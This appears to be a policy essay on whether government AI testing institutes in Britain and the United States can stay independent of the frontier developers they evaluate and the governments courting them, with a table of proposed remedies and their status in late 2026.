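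Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that Burnham abolished the technology department, the institute's original home, and that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned. If the institute ends up under the business secretary, one minister will be responsible both for attracting AI companies and for testing their models.

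Reynolds then publicly explained the government's fears. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain would have a problem if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He thought no country could pass such a law alone. He added that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

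Reynolds seems to have been worried mainly about British businesses and public services losing the use of the best models. Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. Their fear makes the institute's dependence on the companies an argument against giving it powers that would end that dependence.

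The argument has some force, since a company could launch its models in Britain months late or not at all. But voluntary access is also fragile. The institute lost it in September, when Britain had no such law. A British law would not have solved that problem, because an American company facing contradictory demands from London and Washington would very likely have obeyed Washington.

The failure to legislate also makes Britain's bid for leadership harder. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI safety in 2027, and he will be asking other governments for commitments that Britain has not put into its own law. Reynolds could reply that a joint agreement would answer his own objection, because companies cannot easily avoid every large market at once.

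### The American agreements

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

| Arrangement | What companies provide | What is missing or not public |
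|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and leading developers, since 2023 | Models before release | A legal right to insist; any terms on changes to reports |
| US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, later renegotiated | New models | No provision for public transparency in 2024; the new texts |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Models for testing before and after release | The full texts, including any terms on publication |
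| White House framework, 2026 | Powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The framework itself |

Renegotiating the two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions could affect what evaluators later find, even if nobody edits a report. For instance, an agreement that covered only hacking and weapons might give evaluators no right to study whether a model deceives its users. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the new agreements contain such a limit.

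The United States has less need than Britain to attract these companies, because their headquarters are already there. Its conflict comes instead from the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre. The department exists to promote economic growth, and it made the centre the main government contact for industry. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department because promoting growth could conflict with safety testing.

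Unlike the British government, the American government also has power over the companies. The Commerce Department, which runs the American testing centre, can use export controls to take a model off the market, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. An American developer has at least as much reason to avoid offending Commerce as a British official might have to avoid offending a developer that could invest elsewhere.

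### Findings the companies did not stop

UK AISI has often found faults in the products of companies whose investment its government was seeking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report for 2025–26, write that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Narayan has said this work is meant to fix weaknesses before many people use a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the institute's findings in their 2026 system cards, although each had an agreement with the British government.

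These examples show that a partnership does not prevent criticism. They are weaker evidence that it never softens criticism, because a company has good reason to publicise a flaw it has already fixed. Mentioning the fix in a system card makes the company look careful. It would be more revealing if the institute published a serious flaw that a company had refused to fix.

The institute's best-known findings are also less damaging to the companies than they look. In the latest example, Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. That result worries anyone who defends a computer network, but it also advertises how capable the tools are. OpenAI would have more reason to object if the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had worse safeguards than its rivals. The institute tends to publish findings of that kind without company names or leave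 them to system cards, so its record on safeguards is weaker evidence of its independence than the number of its reports suggests.

Some of the institute's work does not flatter the companies. The doubts about safety techniques in the directors' November letter applied to every leading developer. Burnham published the letter while the government was trying to increase investment in AI. Ministers could have withheld it if their main aim had been to keep the companies happy.

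A government that wants investment may also have an economic reason to protect the independence of its testing institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of testing companies and research groups that has grown around the institute and the Bletchley summit. It provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain has a chance to become a leading exporter of these services.

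On this view, the institute's reputation is worth money because foreign customers will pay more for British testing if they trust British testers. A scandal over one softened report could harm the country more than displeasing one company would. The argument is reasonable, but the figures overstate the institute's contribution. Faculty AI, one of the companies that Cavanaugh and Camilleri name, was in business years before the institute existed. The £20 billion is a forecast that depends on the right government policies and would require the industry to grow almost twentyfold.

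A minister can also announce a data centre this month, while the benefits of a reputation for honest testing take years to arrive and may go to a successor. Even politicians who understand the value of a trusted institute could therefore be tempted to sacrifice some of that trust to attract investment.

### When a government dislikes a company

A government's hostility to a company can also distort testing. An institute might test that company's models more often than others, publish only their failures or ignore a result in their favour. The company's rivals would benefit, so the bias could be hard to tell from favouritism towards them.

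Since the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, any director of the American centre has had reason to think that ties to the wrong company are dangerous. A director could respond by judging Anthropic more harshly than the evidence justifies, or by avoiding any finding that seems to help it.

The centre's published scores show no such bias. Its reports on Chinese models often use Anthropic's models as examples of American strength. Decisions made outside the centre are a greater concern. Transformer reports that the centre had only a peripheral part in the export controls on Anthropic's models and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If officials can act against a company without relying on the centre's tests, they have little need to distort them.

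Britain could face a milder version of this problem. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" in a dispute about technology. He was almost certainly referring to Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models. If UK AISI published a damaging report on an xAI model, the company could dismiss it as politically motivated. The institute could best respond by showing that it had run the same tests on other developers' models and published the results in the same detail.

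### Remedies and their status in December 2026

| Proposal | What it would change | Main objection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access in Britain | Companies could not refuse to submit models | They might keep models out of Britain | The business secretary has rejected it |
| A statutory basis for UK AISI | Ministers could not change its duties at will | Regulatory powers could cost it companies' trust | Promised, according to ControlAI, but not enacted |
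| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts the US centre in law, with up to $20 million a year | Leaves it in the Commerce Department for now | In committee in June; not known to have passed |
| Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million and moves the centre out of NIST | Would override some state laws | Still a draft in July; not known to have passed |
| Independent clearing house | Companies no longer choose their own auditors | It would still be a federal body | A think-tank proposal |

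The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to have a legal power to compel access to models. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne's point is strongest for a finished product with many British customers. It is weaker for models that a company uses only in its own laboratories and does not sell in Britain. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and lie beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention, which could reach further than a British law. The government normally has two months to answer a committee, so its response to the November report is due around mid-January 2027.

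Compulsory access would remove a company's simplest means of retaliation, but the government would still want its investment. Ministers could enforce the law leniently against a company that was deciding where to build a data centre.

A statute could fix the institute's duties and protect its right to publish without making it a regulator. This would make it harder for ministers to suppress a finding. ControlAI wants to go further by turning the institute into an independent regulator, though its plan would place that regulator under the technology department, which no longer exists.

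The Tony Blair Institute fears that such a change would end UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body, but it accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. It describes a debate about whether to create one soon or wait until the science is more mature, perhaps giving secretaries of state temporary powers in the meantime. Temporary powers would be quicker to introduce, but they would give control to the politicians who are trying to attract the companies.

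In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre's present work into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to close. Lawmakers wanted more funding, but a rule against exceeding the House appropriations committee's ceiling kept it at $20 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it.

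Moving the centre to a different department might only replace one conflict of interest with another. Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War (formerly Defense) as alternatives. Energy has the computers and the security expertise, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department buys AI, so it could want a favourable result for a system it had already chosen.

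The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the centre license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Most Democrats objected to how broadly the draft would override state laws, and by July the two representatives were trying to pass parts of it separately.

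Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will then take the majority and that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards. This may help the proposals for more funding, but a new majority could prefer a different bill.

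The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent federal clearing house that would accredit private auditors and decide which of them examines each model. Participating companies would pay fees into the system. At present, a developer that dislikes strict testing can hire a more lenient auditor. If the clearing house made the choice, an auditor would have less to gain by pleasing any one developer.

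The federation prefers private auditors because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But its clearing house would also be a federal body, and an administration that controlled it could assign a lenient auditor to a company it favoured or withdraw a strict auditor's accreditation. The fee scheme is optional, so the companies with the most to hide might stay out. A law like the Great American AI Act could prevent that by requiring an audit and having the clearing house choose the auditor.

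Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should do more work that does not require access to unreleased models, such as research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They also want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. The research would make the institute less dependent on the companies it tests, but if early testing shrank, Britain might learn about dangerous capabilities later. Promoting British suppliers would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and would give it its own commercial interest in how they perform.

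Institutes could also make it easier to detect softened reports without waiting for a new law. They could publish the terms on which companies may comment on a report, the date each company received a draft, and a short description of every change made at a company's request. Technical details could stay secret. Companies might resist, but a developer that asks only for factual corrections would lose little from this disclosure.
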